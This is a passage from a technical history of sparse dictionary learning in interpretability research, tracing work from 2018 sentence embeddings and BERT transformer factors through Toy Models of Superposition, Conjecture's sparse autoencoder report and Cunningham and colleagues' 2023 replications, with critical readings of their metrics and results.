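Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), a group based mainly at ETH Zürich, added the measurements that Goh's essay lacks. In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, they trained a recurrent autoencoder that compresses a sentence into 500 numbers and then reproduces the sentence from them. Following Arora and Goh, they ran k-SVD on these vectors, with 2,000 atoms and a fixed limit on how many each sentence could use. They compared this with networks trained with sparsity built in. In the most successful of these, a layer between the encoder and decoder kept only the few largest numbers and set the rest to zero.

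They measured readability with a program instead of human judges. For each dimension, the program takes the ten sentences with the highest values and averages the similarity of all pairs. One of their similarity measures was the distance that the words of one sentence have to travel through a space of word vectors to become the words of the other. They made this distance negative, so scores closer to zero are better.

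| Vectors | Photo captions | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of sentences, for reference | −3.12 | −2.06 |
| Dense vectors, 500 numbers | −3.00 | −1.85 |
| k-SVD, 15 atoms per sentence | −2.86 | −1.88 |
| Sparse layer during training, 15 active | −2.86 | −1.76 |

Both sparse methods scored better than the dense vectors on captions, but k-SVD did not on film dialogue. The limit of 15 atoms per sentence also mattered, because with 100 atoms k-SVD scored worse than the dense vectors on both collections. By the group's rough guide, sentences with related subjects usually score between −2.8 and −2.2, so even in the better results a typical dimension fell just short of a clear theme. However, the measure can miss obvious patterns. One dimension collected sentences beginning "there is a" but scored −3.47 because the program ignores such common words.

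The sparse vectors also lost information. The k-SVD vectors did worse than the dense ones on all eleven of the standard language tasks tested, while the vectors from the sparse layer with 15 active numbers beat the dense ones on three. Trifonov and colleagues concluded that it is worth building sparsity in during training, because the network then learns to work with sparse vectors. In 2018, their results gave researchers some reason to stop decomposing finished networks.

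### Word factors at Berkeley

The Berkeley group, which included Bruno Olshausen of the 1996 paper on image patches, came to the problem from the theory of vision. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, went back to fixed word vectors. They used the standard reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty and allowed no negative coefficients. They objected to coefficients of only zero and one, because components vary in strength from word to word, and to a fixed number of atoms per word, because some words have more components than others. They used FISTA to find the coefficients for 100 words at a time, then adjusted the dictionary by one step to fit those words better. Repeating this 200,000 times took two to three hours on one consumer graphics card. The result was 1,000 directions, which they called word factors, for vectors of 300 numbers.

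They named each factor after the words on which it was strongest. The factor "medical" had hospital, physician and nurse near the top, and "superlative" had strongest, funniest and largest. They could not find a meaning for slightly fewer than 10% of the factors. Some of these were weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others seemed to respond to rare words regardless of meaning. The group suspected that this was partly because their sampling showed the algorithm common words more often.

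With named factors, they could write out what a word's vector contains. The vector for "apple" is 0.16 fruit, 0.22 mobile devices, 0.11 organism and 0.09 dessert, with 0.42 left over for factors they did not list. "China" has a factor for pottery, because the training text did not distinguish capital letters. Some results were useful for finding quirks in the vectors:

- "King" had a strong "bedding" factor in vectors trained on a general crawl of the web, where people write about king-size beds. The factor was absent from vectors trained only on Wikipedia.
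- "Sing" scored high on a "present tense" factor in fastText, a method that builds word vectors partly from fragments of spelling. The likely cause is that the word ends in "ing".

They also added factors to word vectors and looked for the nearest word. Adding the "vehicle" factor to "hospital" gave "ambulance", and subtracting "military" from "soldier" gave "man".

For a numerical test, Zhang and colleagues used analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" The usual method computes B − A + C and picks the word with the nearest vector, which is often related but wrong. For "bad is to worse as cheap is to what?", it picks "cheapest". To filter out such answers, they first grouped factors that tend to be active on the same words, then required the answer to score higher on the relevant group than the words on the other side of the relation. For example, an answer in the "female" position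 had to score higher on the female group than the male words did.

| Word vectors | Plain arithmetic, % correct | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 72.69 | 77.96 |
| Skip-gram | 72.70 | 76.63 |
| CBOW | 72.56 | 75.59 |
| fastText | 74.42 | 75.86 |

Across 14 kinds of analogy and four sets of vectors, the filter raised the score in 50 of 56 cases and lowered it in three. But the filter uses information that plain arithmetic does not, namely which group of factors each kind of analogy depends on. The gain is good evidence that the factors correspond to relations such as gender and tense, and weaker evidence that these vectors would improve results on a task where the relevant factor is unknown.

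Near the end of the paper, the group said their work was limited to vectors that ignore the sentence a word appears in. They added that preliminary results on transformers looked similar.

### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

In March 2021, Yun, Chen and colleagues published *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, which studied BERT, a transformer language model that Google had released in 2018. BERT has 12 layers and represents each token as 768 numbers at every layer. At the time, researchers usually studied such models with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations to predict a property such as part of speech. A probe can only test for a property the researcher has already thought of, and Yun and colleagues wanted a method that could find structure researchers hadn't anticipated.

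They treated the residual stream as a context-dependent word embedding. Because each layer adds to that stream, they reasoned that the activation at any layer contains the earlier layers' outputs, so one dictionary should work for all layers. They pooled activations from the different layers and learned a single set of directions, which they called transformer factors. They used the same objective as the 2019 paper, with the L1 penalty weighted at 0.27, and likewise alternated between solving for the coefficients and updating the directions.

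The update gave less weight to frequent tokens, because words like "the" would otherwise have dominated the dictionary. The researchers ran FISTA for 1,000 iterations on each batch of 200 activations, though they noted that 300 were usually enough. Training took 200,000 batches and about two days on a single graphics card.

That makes at most 40 million activations. Bricken and colleagues later used 8 billion for a smaller network, which would have taken that card more than a year at the same speed per activation.

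To find out where in the network each factor arises, they scored its importance at each layer by averaging its 1,000 largest coefficients there, then plotted the scores by layer. Factors whose curves peaked in the early layers and then slowly declined mostly stood for one meaning of one word. Those whose curves rose gradually and peaked late stood for patterns across a phrase or a longer stretch of text. They found no pattern in the same curves for the 768 raw dimensions.

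The curves are easy to read but a little rough. They use only the strongest examples and do not correct for the length of the activation vectors, so a layer with longer vectors would tend to have larger coefficients for every factor.

### The factor for "left"

Factor 30 is the paper's best example. At layer 0, before the model has used any context, the factor is strongest on the word "left" in every sense, including left wings, left hands and people who left their families. At layer 2 most of the strongest examples are the verb, as in leaving a place, and at layer 4 all of them are. Arora and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in the vector for "tie", but here the change across layers shows the model using the surrounding words to resolve it.

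Yun and colleagues then checked the factor on the Brown corpus, a collection of American English in which linguists have marked each word's part of speech. They collected sentences that use "left" as a verb and sentences that use it as any other part of speech. The factor's average coefficient was the same for both groups at layer 0 and higher for the verbs at layer 2. At layer 4, the coefficient alone nearly separated the two groups. They fitted a logistic regression, which here amounts to choosing a cut-off on a single number, and compared it with two systems that label parts of speech. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted verbs that are verbs, with recall, the share of verbs that the system finds.

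| Classifier | Precision, % | Recall, % | F1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tagger (averaged perceptron) | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Factor 30 at layer 4, one number | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

The result shows that by layer 4 BERT has separated the verb "left" from other uses of the word, almost entirely along one direction. The algorithm found that direction without labels. I would not read the table as a victory over supervised systems, though the paper roughly presents it that way.

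The two taggers label every word, while the cut-off for factor 30 was fitted to this one word using the Brown corpus's labels. The gap to fine-tuned BERT is 0.2 points, and the paper does not give the number of sentences in the test.

Yun and colleagues didn't compare the factor with an ordinary probe, trained on all 768 numbers at layer 4 to make the same distinction, or with the best single neuron. Either might do as well or better, so the test can't show that dictionary learning was necessary to find the direction. They also didn't change the factor's strength and look at BERT's output, as Goh had done with his captions, so the test can't show whether later layers use this direction. The test also covers only one word, "left". In a note in the June 2021 workshop version, Yun and colleagues concede that a similar factor for "light" as a noun also responds to "light-brown".

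### Patterns across a sentence

The factors that peaked in later layers were less expected. Factor 13 responds to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as 56 inches (140 cm). Yun and colleagues checked its 200 strongest examples at each of four layers. None fitted the pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. At the earlier layers, the factor responded to brackets and numbers, which are parts of the pattern. Other factors represented misfortunes, the paired years of football seasons, and lists of nouns.

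They also tested one explanation by writing new text. Factor 35 seemed to respond to runs of adjectives, and one of its strongest examples was a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They altered the sentence and measured the factor again at layer 8:

| Text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
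| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| New sentence praising a book with several adjectives | 7.9 |
| First adjectives removed, leaving "thrilling" | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives replaced by a placeholder | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues took the numbers as confirmation of their label, because texts closer to the pattern score higher. But the label seems too simple, since four neutral adjectives in a row, a perfect example of the pattern, score lower than a sentence with most of its list removed. The factor may respond at least as much to the opinionated language of reviews, the source of most of its strongest examples, as to the pattern.

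The Berkeley group used LIME, a general tool, to find which words mattered to the factors that depended on the longest stretches of text. LIME hides random words in a passage, records how the factor's coefficient changes, and fits a weight to each word from the results. One of these factors responded to repetitive text, whatever the repeated words were. Another responded to the opening of a biography, with high weights on the name, date of birth, family and career.

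The group could not separate these factors from the phrase-level ones using the importance curves, so they sorted them by hand. They published an interactive website to address suspicions of cherry-picking, but did not report what share of all the factors made sense.

### How large the dictionary was

Yun and colleagues wrote that the number of factors is "typically" larger than the number of dimensions, which would make the dictionary overcomplete. Two years later, Bricken and colleagues described the same result as "an undercomplete basis of features". The optimisation appendix in the Yun paper gives the 768 dimensions, the penalty and the training time, but not the number of factors. The highest-numbered factor in the main text is 322, which fits either description.

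The difference matters because only an overcomplete dictionary could be evidence of superposition. The two groups may have been counting differently. All 12 layers together have 9,216 dimensions, so a dictionary of 2,000 directions, for example, would be overcomplete for one layer but undercomplete for the whole network. Bricken and colleagues do not explain their choice of word.

### Who took it up

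Synced (2021), a technology news site, covered the BERT paper in early April, within weeks of its release, and described it as the work of a team led by Yann LeCun, the Facebook researcher who was its last author. The group published its code, and the paper appeared at a workshop that June.

Citations show little further work before 2022. Goh's essay led to the Zürich study of sentences, and the Berkeley group's 2019 paper led to its own 2021 paper. The two lines of work were mostly separate, since neither Berkeley paper cites Goh or the Zürich group. When Bricken and colleagues reviewed dictionary learning on transformers in 2023, they mentioned nothing between Yun and colleagues and Anthropic's own work of 2022. Their review is short and may have left things out, but they were well placed to know of any substantial follow-up.

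The blog post *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* describes a later attempt by an outsider to build on the BERT paper. The post is undated, but its writer knew of Anthropic's toy models and not yet of its 2023 results. The writer called the BERT paper the most promising work in the field so far and adapted its code to GPT-type models, adding the option of learning dictionaries after each attention layer. According to the post, the original code used only every other layer in practice, which fits the even-numbered layers that the paper discusses. The writer stopped before training a dictionary because they lacked the computing power.

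## Toy Models of Superposition and Conjecture's report, September to December 2022

The groups that had applied dictionary methods to deep networks could not check whether the directions they found were right, because nobody knew the right ones. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues from Anthropic and Harvard avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They wanted to know whether superposition, which Arora's and Goh's work had suggested years earlier, really occurs in neural networks, and they knew of no clear demonstration. They did not use a dictionary method.

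### More features than dimensions

Each input to the small network is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number stands for one feature. With probability $S$, the sparsity, a feature is absent and its number is zero. Otherwise the number falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

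Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important features. The network is an autoencoder with long, sparse lists at the two ends and a short, dense list in the middle, the reverse of a sparse autoencoder.

The simplest experiment had five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues showed that a version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the data.

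Two features that share one dimension show why both the ReLU and sparsity matter. Let $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then $h = 1$. Multiplying by the weights again gives 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output matches the input. The same holds if only the second feature is active. If both are active at strength 1, they cancel, $h$ is 0 and the network loses both. Sharing a dimension therefore causes errors only when both features are active, which is rare when features are sparse.

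The cost is easy to compare with that of the alternative, which is to store one feature perfectly and always output the average value of the other. If the features are equally important and each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, sharing has an average squared error of $p^2/3$ and keeping one has $p/3 - p^2/4$:

| Chance that each feature is active | Error if they share | Error if the network keeps one |
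|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 10% | 0.003 | 0.031 |

The two errors are equal at $p = 4/7$, or about 57%, and below that sharing gives the smaller error. Elhage and colleagues did this kind of calculation for a range of sparsities and importances, and also trained ten networks at each setting. Both methods showed a sharp boundary between settings where the network stores the second feature in superposition and settings where it does not. The group called this a phase change.

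Larger networks behaved similarly. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the stored features formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, though Elhage and colleagues suspected this was partly peculiar to their set-up. They also trained networks to compute absolute values. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons can serve 20 features. On sparse data, networks with 40 neurons computed the absolute values of more than 40 features, with some errors. This matters for language models, which have to compute with their features as well as store them.

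Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results from an early draft of "Toy Models of Superposition", and the two at OpenAI found this surprisingly easy. The experiments show that training can produce superposition. They are weaker evidence that it does so in language models, because Elhage and colleagues designed the training data to be sparse. For real networks, they could only argue that superposition would explain the polysemantic neurons that researchers had already seen.

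### Three remedies

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition mainly for safety reasons. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could start to show that it has no mechanism for, say, deliberately deceiving people. They saw three ways to get such a list.

The first approach was to train models without superposition. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the middle layer removes superposition but increases the error. "Toy Models of Superposition" expected the increase to be large in a language model, because many useful features are very rare. A model may store information about a person whose name appears less than once in a million tokens, and superposition lets it represent many such features without a separate neuron for each. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons for each token, might reduce the increase in error by allowing more neurons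 for the same amount of compute.

The second was to train a model as usual and then find an overcomplete dictionary for its activations. This doesn't affect the model's performance, and Elhage and colleagues described it as "a relatively standard sparse coding (or dictionary learning) problem". They expected it to be harder than the first approach in other ways; for example, nobody knows how many features to look for.

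The third approach combined the first two. A trained network should have roughly the amount of superposition that minimizes its error, and error changes little near its minimum. Training could therefore reduce superposition slightly with almost no increase in error, which would make the dictionary problem easier to solve afterwards.

In September 2022, Anthropic's researchers saw finding a dictionary as a standard problem, but they thought it and the other two approaches would be very difficult in a large language model. They tried all three over the next year. Bricken and colleagues report that they gave up on training networks for sparse activity because those networks still had polysemantic neurons.

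### Data with known features

Three months later, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, took up the second approach. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted their first results in December 2022 as an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They too began with features they knew, but they made the activations directly instead of training a network to produce them:

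1. They picked 512 directions of length one at random in a space of 256 dimensions. These were the true features.
2. For each data point they switched on about five features on average, with some features more likely than others.
3. They gave each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1, multiplied its direction by that strength, and added up the results.

They also wanted some features to occur together, as features surely do in real text. They took one random sample from a distribution with correlated entries and used it to set each feature's probability of being active. This correlated only the probabilities. Once those were fixed, the features in the test occurred independently of one another, as a reader pointed out and Conjecture conceded.

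The interference was also mild. By the same rough calculation as for Goh's atoms, the total interference on an absent feature is typically about 0.08, compared with an average strength of 0.5 for an active feature. Two readers of the report thought it was unrealistic to have only twice as many features as dimensions.

The autoencoder had a ReLU encoder and a decoder with directions of length one. Unlike the autoencoder that Anthropic later used, it had no offset in the decoder. For $h$ input dimensions and $J$ dictionary directions, the loss was

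$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{h}\|x - Dc\|^2 + \frac{\alpha}{J}\sum_j |c_j|$$

Here $c$ is the list of coefficients, the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. The design is close to the 2017 autoencoder for word vectors, but it uses the L1 penalty that Subramanian and colleagues had rejected.

### Mean max cosine similarity

Since the group knew the true features, they could measure directly how well the autoencoder found them. An autoencoder can learn the features in any order, so they first had to match them up. For each true feature, they took the cosine of its angle to every learned direction and kept the highest. Mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS, is the average of these highest values over all $G$ true features:

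$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(D_j, F_g)$$

For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the autoencoder has learned three directions:

| Learned direction | Cosine with (1, 0) | Cosine with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The best match for the first feature is 0.96 and for the second 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.88. The third direction matches neither feature but does not lower the score, so a large dictionary can contain any number of useless directions without penalty. The measure can also count one learned direction twice. A dictionary whose only direction lies halfway between the two features would score 0.71, although it cannot distinguish them. Such accidental matches matter less in 256 dimensions, where 512 random directions would score only about 0.19.

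### What the autoencoder recovered

With 512 dictionary directions, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely when $\alpha$ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With $\alpha$ held at 0.1, recovery was nearly complete for dictionaries from one to eight times the true size, and it declined only slowly beyond that. These results were encouraging for work on real networks, where nobody knows exactly what $\alpha$ or the dictionary size should be.

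Conjecture's group found that larger dictionaries seemed to need a larger $\alpha$, and presented this as a complication in the search for settings. The effect came largely from their own formula, which divided the penalty by the dictionary size, $J$. Multiplying the whole loss by 256 doesn't move its minimum, and makes the penalty on each coefficient $256\alpha/J$. When the dictionary grows eightfold, that penalty falls to an eighth, so $\alpha$ has to grow eightfold to compensate. One reader suspected in the comments that the loss contained this division, since adding useless directions should not change the right penalty. The group confirmed it and defended it as practical. Sharkey later called it "pretty silly of me" and credited Logan Smith, who worked on the later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, with identifying the problem.

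The group reported "slight surprise" that the method had worked. They had thought an autoencoder might well reconstruct the data accurately from the wrong directions, and a couple of other researchers working on the problem had also been unsure. They knew of reasons for optimism, including a textbook proof that minimising an L1 penalty can recover sparse features and a 2022 paper on autoencoders by Whittington and colleagues. Olshausen and Field's solver had also passed a similar test in 1996. The new finding was that a single trained encoder step could replace the solver, at least on this data. The group said they posted early mainly to let others know that they needed no "fancy sparse coding methods".

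In an appendix they tried adding noise to the input, as Subramanian and colleagues had done. This also recovered the features, but slightly less well, and added another setting to tune.

The group had reason to doubt reconstruction, since they found that an autoencoder could reconstruct the data well and still miss the true features when $\alpha$ was too low. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported a similar failure on other artificial data with known features, where sparse autoencoders reconstructed the data well without recovering the features. The 2022 success may therefore have depended on how the group made their data.

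### Choosing settings without an answer key

The true features of a real network aren't known, so the group looked for signs of a good setting that they could measure without them. They tested three of these signs on the artificial data.

A hidden unit is dead if it no longer responds to any input. The group counted a unit as dead if it stayed inactive for 500 batches of data. Dictionaries no larger than the true number of features almost never had dead units, presumably because every unit had something to represent. Larger dictionaries had spare units, and the penalty eventually made some of them inactive. The largest dictionary without dead units had exactly 512 directions, and the strongest penalty at which it had none was 0.177, which was inside the good band.

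As the L1 coefficient $\alpha$ rises, the reconstruction error stays nearly flat for a while and then jumps. The L1 part of the loss has a similar flat stretch before it falls to zero. Feature recovery was good where the two flat stretches overlapped. If the dictionary is too small, there is no plateau, because any increase in sparsity reduces accuracy. Conjecture combined the two losses into one score, but it was hard to interpret and they dropped it from the later update.

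The third sign was agreement between dictionaries. Two dictionaries that have both found the true features should match, so the group measured the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones. They expected a dictionary that was too small to learn mixtures of features, which would lower the score. If both dictionaries were too large, their spare directions would differ, which would also lower it. The score should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size, and on the artificial data it did.

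The argument about small dictionaries has a gap. The group acknowledged that a small dictionary might learn only the most common true features, instead of mixtures. A larger dictionary would learn those too, so the two would agree well even though the smaller one had missed most features.

### A six-layer language model

The group then trained their own language model, a transformer with six layers and 31 million parameters, on text from Wikipedia. Its residual stream had 256 dimensions and each MLP layer had 1,024 neurons. They trained autoencoders on those neurons' activations and reported mainly on the second layer, which was roughly typical of the others.

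The three signs gave three different pictures:

| Sign | Result on the language model |
|---|---|
| Dead units | None, even with 102,400 directions |
| Plateaus in the loss | A sharp drop at about 1,000 directions and a flat region at about 32,000, but no clear peak |
| Agreement between dictionaries | MMCS never above about 0.4 |

An MMCS of 0.4 is well above chance, since random directions in 1,024 dimensions would score less than 0.15 even against the largest dictionary. The dictionaries had some overlap, but most of what each one learned did not match the others.

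The group listed possible causes. Their dictionaries might have been too small or trained too briefly. Real activations might contain noise, or a feature might be a spread of directions instead of a single one. The artificial data might also have been a poor model of real activations, with too few features per dimension and with negative values that real MLP activations rarely take. A researcher at Anthropic commented under the post that a team there was doing very similar work and had found clear bends in the loss on artificial data but none yet on real data.

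Sharkey later concluded that undertraining was the likely cause, and the figures support this. The group collected about 15 million activation vectors, which is fewer than 150 for each direction in the largest dictionary. Bricken and colleagues later had about 61,000 for each direction in their largest dictionary.

### The estimate of 100,000 features

Taken at face value, the absence of dead units meant that even 102,400 directions were not too many. The group treated this as "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model held more than 100,000 features in superposition. They compared this number with the 256 dimensions of the residual stream and got more than 400 features per dimension. Dividing instead by the 1,024 neurons that the autoencoders took as input would give about 100 features per neuron.

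The evidence was even weaker than the group's caveats suggested. Units die during training, so an autoencoder that has not trained for long enough will have few dead units however many features there are. In the first layer some units did die at around 10,000 directions, and the group wondered in the appendix whether longer training would have killed more units in the larger dictionaries. The group also divided the penalty by the dictionary size, which would have left fewer dead units in the larger dictionaries because the penalty is what makes spare units die. At any given $\alpha$, the penalty on each coefficient was a hundredth as large with 102,400 directions as with 1,024.

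The number nonetheless shaped the group's expectations. If it was right, they wrote, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them. They also doubted that anyone could repeat the work often enough to monitor a model during training. They found Anthropic's first remedy, building models without superposition, "increasingly attractive", though Anthropic was then beginning to find that it worked badly. They still expected to continue with sparse coding, because they thought the remaining problems for small models would not take a major research or engineering effort.

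Training sparse autoencoders has proved practical for at least some large models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes training them on activations from GPT-4.

After the two papers of autumn 2023 had come out, Sharkey posted a list of regrets under the report, although on the whole he was fairly happy with it and believed that it had saved the field some time. Apart from the division by dictionary size, he regretted the language-model results, which he called "underwhelming". He also wished he had not published a specific number of features, because many people had read too much into it despite all the warnings. Conjecture's comment thread also has his list of problems that sparse autoencoders in general had left open:

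- They find directions that are easy to separate in the activations, which may not be the ones the network uses, and they probably split features too finely.
- They do not describe how features interact.
- They do not deal well with attention heads that do several unrelated things.
- The L1 penalty makes the coefficients too small, as in the triangle example.

The division and the undertraining were mistakes in applying the method, which later groups could fix without any new idea, but the open problems come from the method itself.

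### The April 2023 update

The group had little time for the project after December, but they did some more work in January and February and published it as ten slides at the end of April 2023. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge changed the comparison by making the artificial data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions, and the language model far smaller. It still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions and each MLP layer only 64 neurons.

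This time the plots for the artificial data and the language model looked much more alike. The group estimated, very tentatively, that the third layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. That is roughly a tenth as many per neuron as they had inferred for the larger model.

They also looked at what the features responded to. From a sample that they labelled by hand, they estimated that about 600 were easy to label. The slides describe 31 features from a random sample, among them:

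- full stops after "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr"
- the 9 in dates such as 19xx
- commas after numbers
- Greek letters
- the words "score" and "upvotes"
- the token "rational" together with words about terrorists

The notes mark six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly so, and one as broken or dead. About five more, such as the last in the list, combine things with no obvious connection. That leaves about 19 clean features, or roughly 60% of the sample, which fits the estimate of 600 if the dictionary had about 1,000 directions. The highest feature number in the sample is 984.

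The labels are weaker evidence than the count suggests. The people who trained the autoencoder also judged the features, and they did not label the model's 64 neurons, or random directions, for comparison. Most of the features are also close to individual tokens or punctuation, which is perhaps all that a model with a 16-dimensional residual stream can represent. Sharkey and colleagues listed this comparison as a next step, along with studying larger language models, automating the labelling and editing a model through its features. By early June another group had reproduced the results on artificial data and planned to work on larger models and automated labelling.

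## From forum replications to a paper: Cunningham and colleagues, June to September 2023

By early June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who also publishes as Logan Smith, had reproduced Conjecture's results on artificial data. They reported their progress in five posts between 2 June and 17 July on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked forums for AI safety research. They released a paper with three co-authors in September.

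### Two replications

The first post, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, reported no new finding. Its main contribution was open code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. Cunningham and Riggs noted that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also repeated the experiment. Within seven weeks, Cunningham and Riggs had started on all the next steps they had listed, beginning with small transformers.

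On 16 June they reported on a small transformer, as Conjecture had in its April slides. The June model had six layers, 32 dimensions in the residual stream and 128 neurons in each MLP layer, and it took about nine hours to train on four consumer graphics cards. It was a poor language model, with a loss of 5.13, which is equivalent to guessing the next token from about 170 equally likely ones.

The autoencoders trained on this model behaved much as Conjecture's had. Once Cunningham and Riggs stopped dividing the L1 penalty by the dictionary size, one penalty setting worked across a wide range of sizes. They also checked whether the autoencoders had just rediscovered the neurons, in which case each direction would involve only one or a few of them. By their estimate, the directions that recurred across dictionaries were each spread over about 85 of the 128 neurons, compared with 82 for a random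 direction. Under some models of superposition, features were expected to use fewer neurons, because that makes them easier to separate from noise.

### Features that recur and features that do not

Robert Huben, who had written an explanation of Conjecture's report for newcomers, compared the dictionaries of six autoencoders, with 256 to 8,192 directions, that Cunningham had trained on the small transformer. Conjecture had averaged the best-match cosine similarities between two dictionaries, but Huben looked at the distribution of individual values. He showed in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, posted on 22 June, that the similarities fell into two groups, one near 1 and one near 0.3.

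The lower group looked like chance, since random vectors gave nearly the same distribution of scores when Huben substituted them for both dictionaries. A score of 0.3 is not unusual in 128 dimensions when each direction is compared with thousands of candidates.

More than 90% of the directions in the smallest dictionary had a close match in a larger one, compared with fewer than 25% in the dictionary of 4,096. The number of matched directions still grew with dictionary size, but the number of unmatched ones grew faster.

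An average score like Conjecture's could hide this split. If a quarter of the directions score 1 and the rest score 0.3, the mean is about 0.48, which looks like mediocre agreement throughout. Conjecture's disappointing 0.4 on its larger model may have come from a similar split. Huben could not say whether the unmatched directions were dead units, fits to noise, or real features that the larger dictionary had missed. He also did not test whether the matched directions meant anything.

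### A dollar sign in Pythia-70M

Riggs addressed the question of meaning on 5 July in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. He had switched to Pythia-70M, a small open model from EleutherAI, a research group that works largely through volunteers on the chat platform Discord. He trained the autoencoder on the activity of the 2,048 neurons in one MLP layer.

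Most of the post examines a single feature, which was strongest on the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. Riggs tried several ways of proving himself wrong:

- He looked at examples across the whole range of activity as well as the strongest. A dollar sign in front of a sum of money barely activated the feature, at 0.14 compared with 5 for a clear LaTeX case.
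- He put every token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, in front of the phrase "for all $". Only 97 of them lowered the feature's activity, and the ones that lowered it most had to do with money.
- He subtracted the feature from the model's activations. The model's predictions changed only on tokens related to LaTeX.
- He counted the neurons involved and got somewhere between 3 and 80, depending on the threshold, so the feature was not just one neuron under another name.

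The evidence for the other 600 is much weaker. Riggs spent about two minutes on each of the 70 features that best matched a second dictionary, and the total seems to be based mainly on such matches. Most of the poorly matched features were dead. He later added that dictionaries trained on more data contained meaningful features that had no match in a second dictionary, so looking for agreement between dictionaries misses some real features.

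### Scoring hundreds of features

The 17 July post used the automated interpretability score in place of Riggs's two-minute checks. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five passages where the feature was highly active. GPT-3.5 then predicted the feature's activation on each token of five more highly active passages and five random ones.

In one MLP layer, the learned features scored higher than the layer's neurons, random directions, and the directions from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the data least resembles a bell curve. About the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components were easy to interpret, but the later ones were no better than neurons. The learned dictionary had 2,048 directions, the same as the number of neurons, so it was not overcomplete.

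On the residual stream, the learned features scored no higher than the raw dimensions. Cunningham traced this to the scoring. Some raw dimensions stay high throughout certain passages, such as those full of numbers. Suppose such a dimension has values of 8, 10, 9 and 7 on four tokens of a top passage and 1, 0, 2 and 1 on four tokens of a random one. The explanation "passages of numbers" predicts 9 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second. The correlation over all eight tokens is 0.97, although the explanation accounts for none of the variation within either passage. When Cunningham scored the two kinds of passage separately, the learned features scored higher on both.

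### Who did the work, and who paid

In June, Cunningham opened a thread in EleutherAI's Discord channel for community projects, and the work moved there, where anyone could read along or offer to help. He was also a fellow that summer at MATS, an AI safety training programme. His cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, and the programme consisted of four weeks of remote study, eight weeks of research in Berkeley and a four-month extension.

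Cunningham handled the automated scoring and the MLP layers, Aidan Ewart ran the experiments on changing the model's behaviour, and Riggs studied individual features and the links between them. These three share first authorship, and the other two authors are Huben and Lee Sharkey. Sharkey had led the Conjecture report that the group was building on, and had since moved to Apollo Research. Three of the five listed EleutherAI as an affiliation.

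The money came in small amounts from several funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety, biosecurity and other causes, paid Riggs a stipend. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024*, the fund's report on its grants, that the stipend was $40,000 every six months for two years and that the fund supported Cunningham for the same work. Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy, and AI Safety Support funded Cunningham's time at MATS.

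Training one of the group's autoencoders took under an hour on a single data-centre graphics card, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied EleutherAI with the machines. Scoring features was a more pressing expense. In June, Cunningham and Riggs estimated that each query to OpenAI's models cost about 20 cents, and they asked on the forum for a few thousand dollars. OpenAI then gave them credits. EleutherAI later estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents each, and reduced the total to $1,300 by using open models.

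### The autoencoder in the paper

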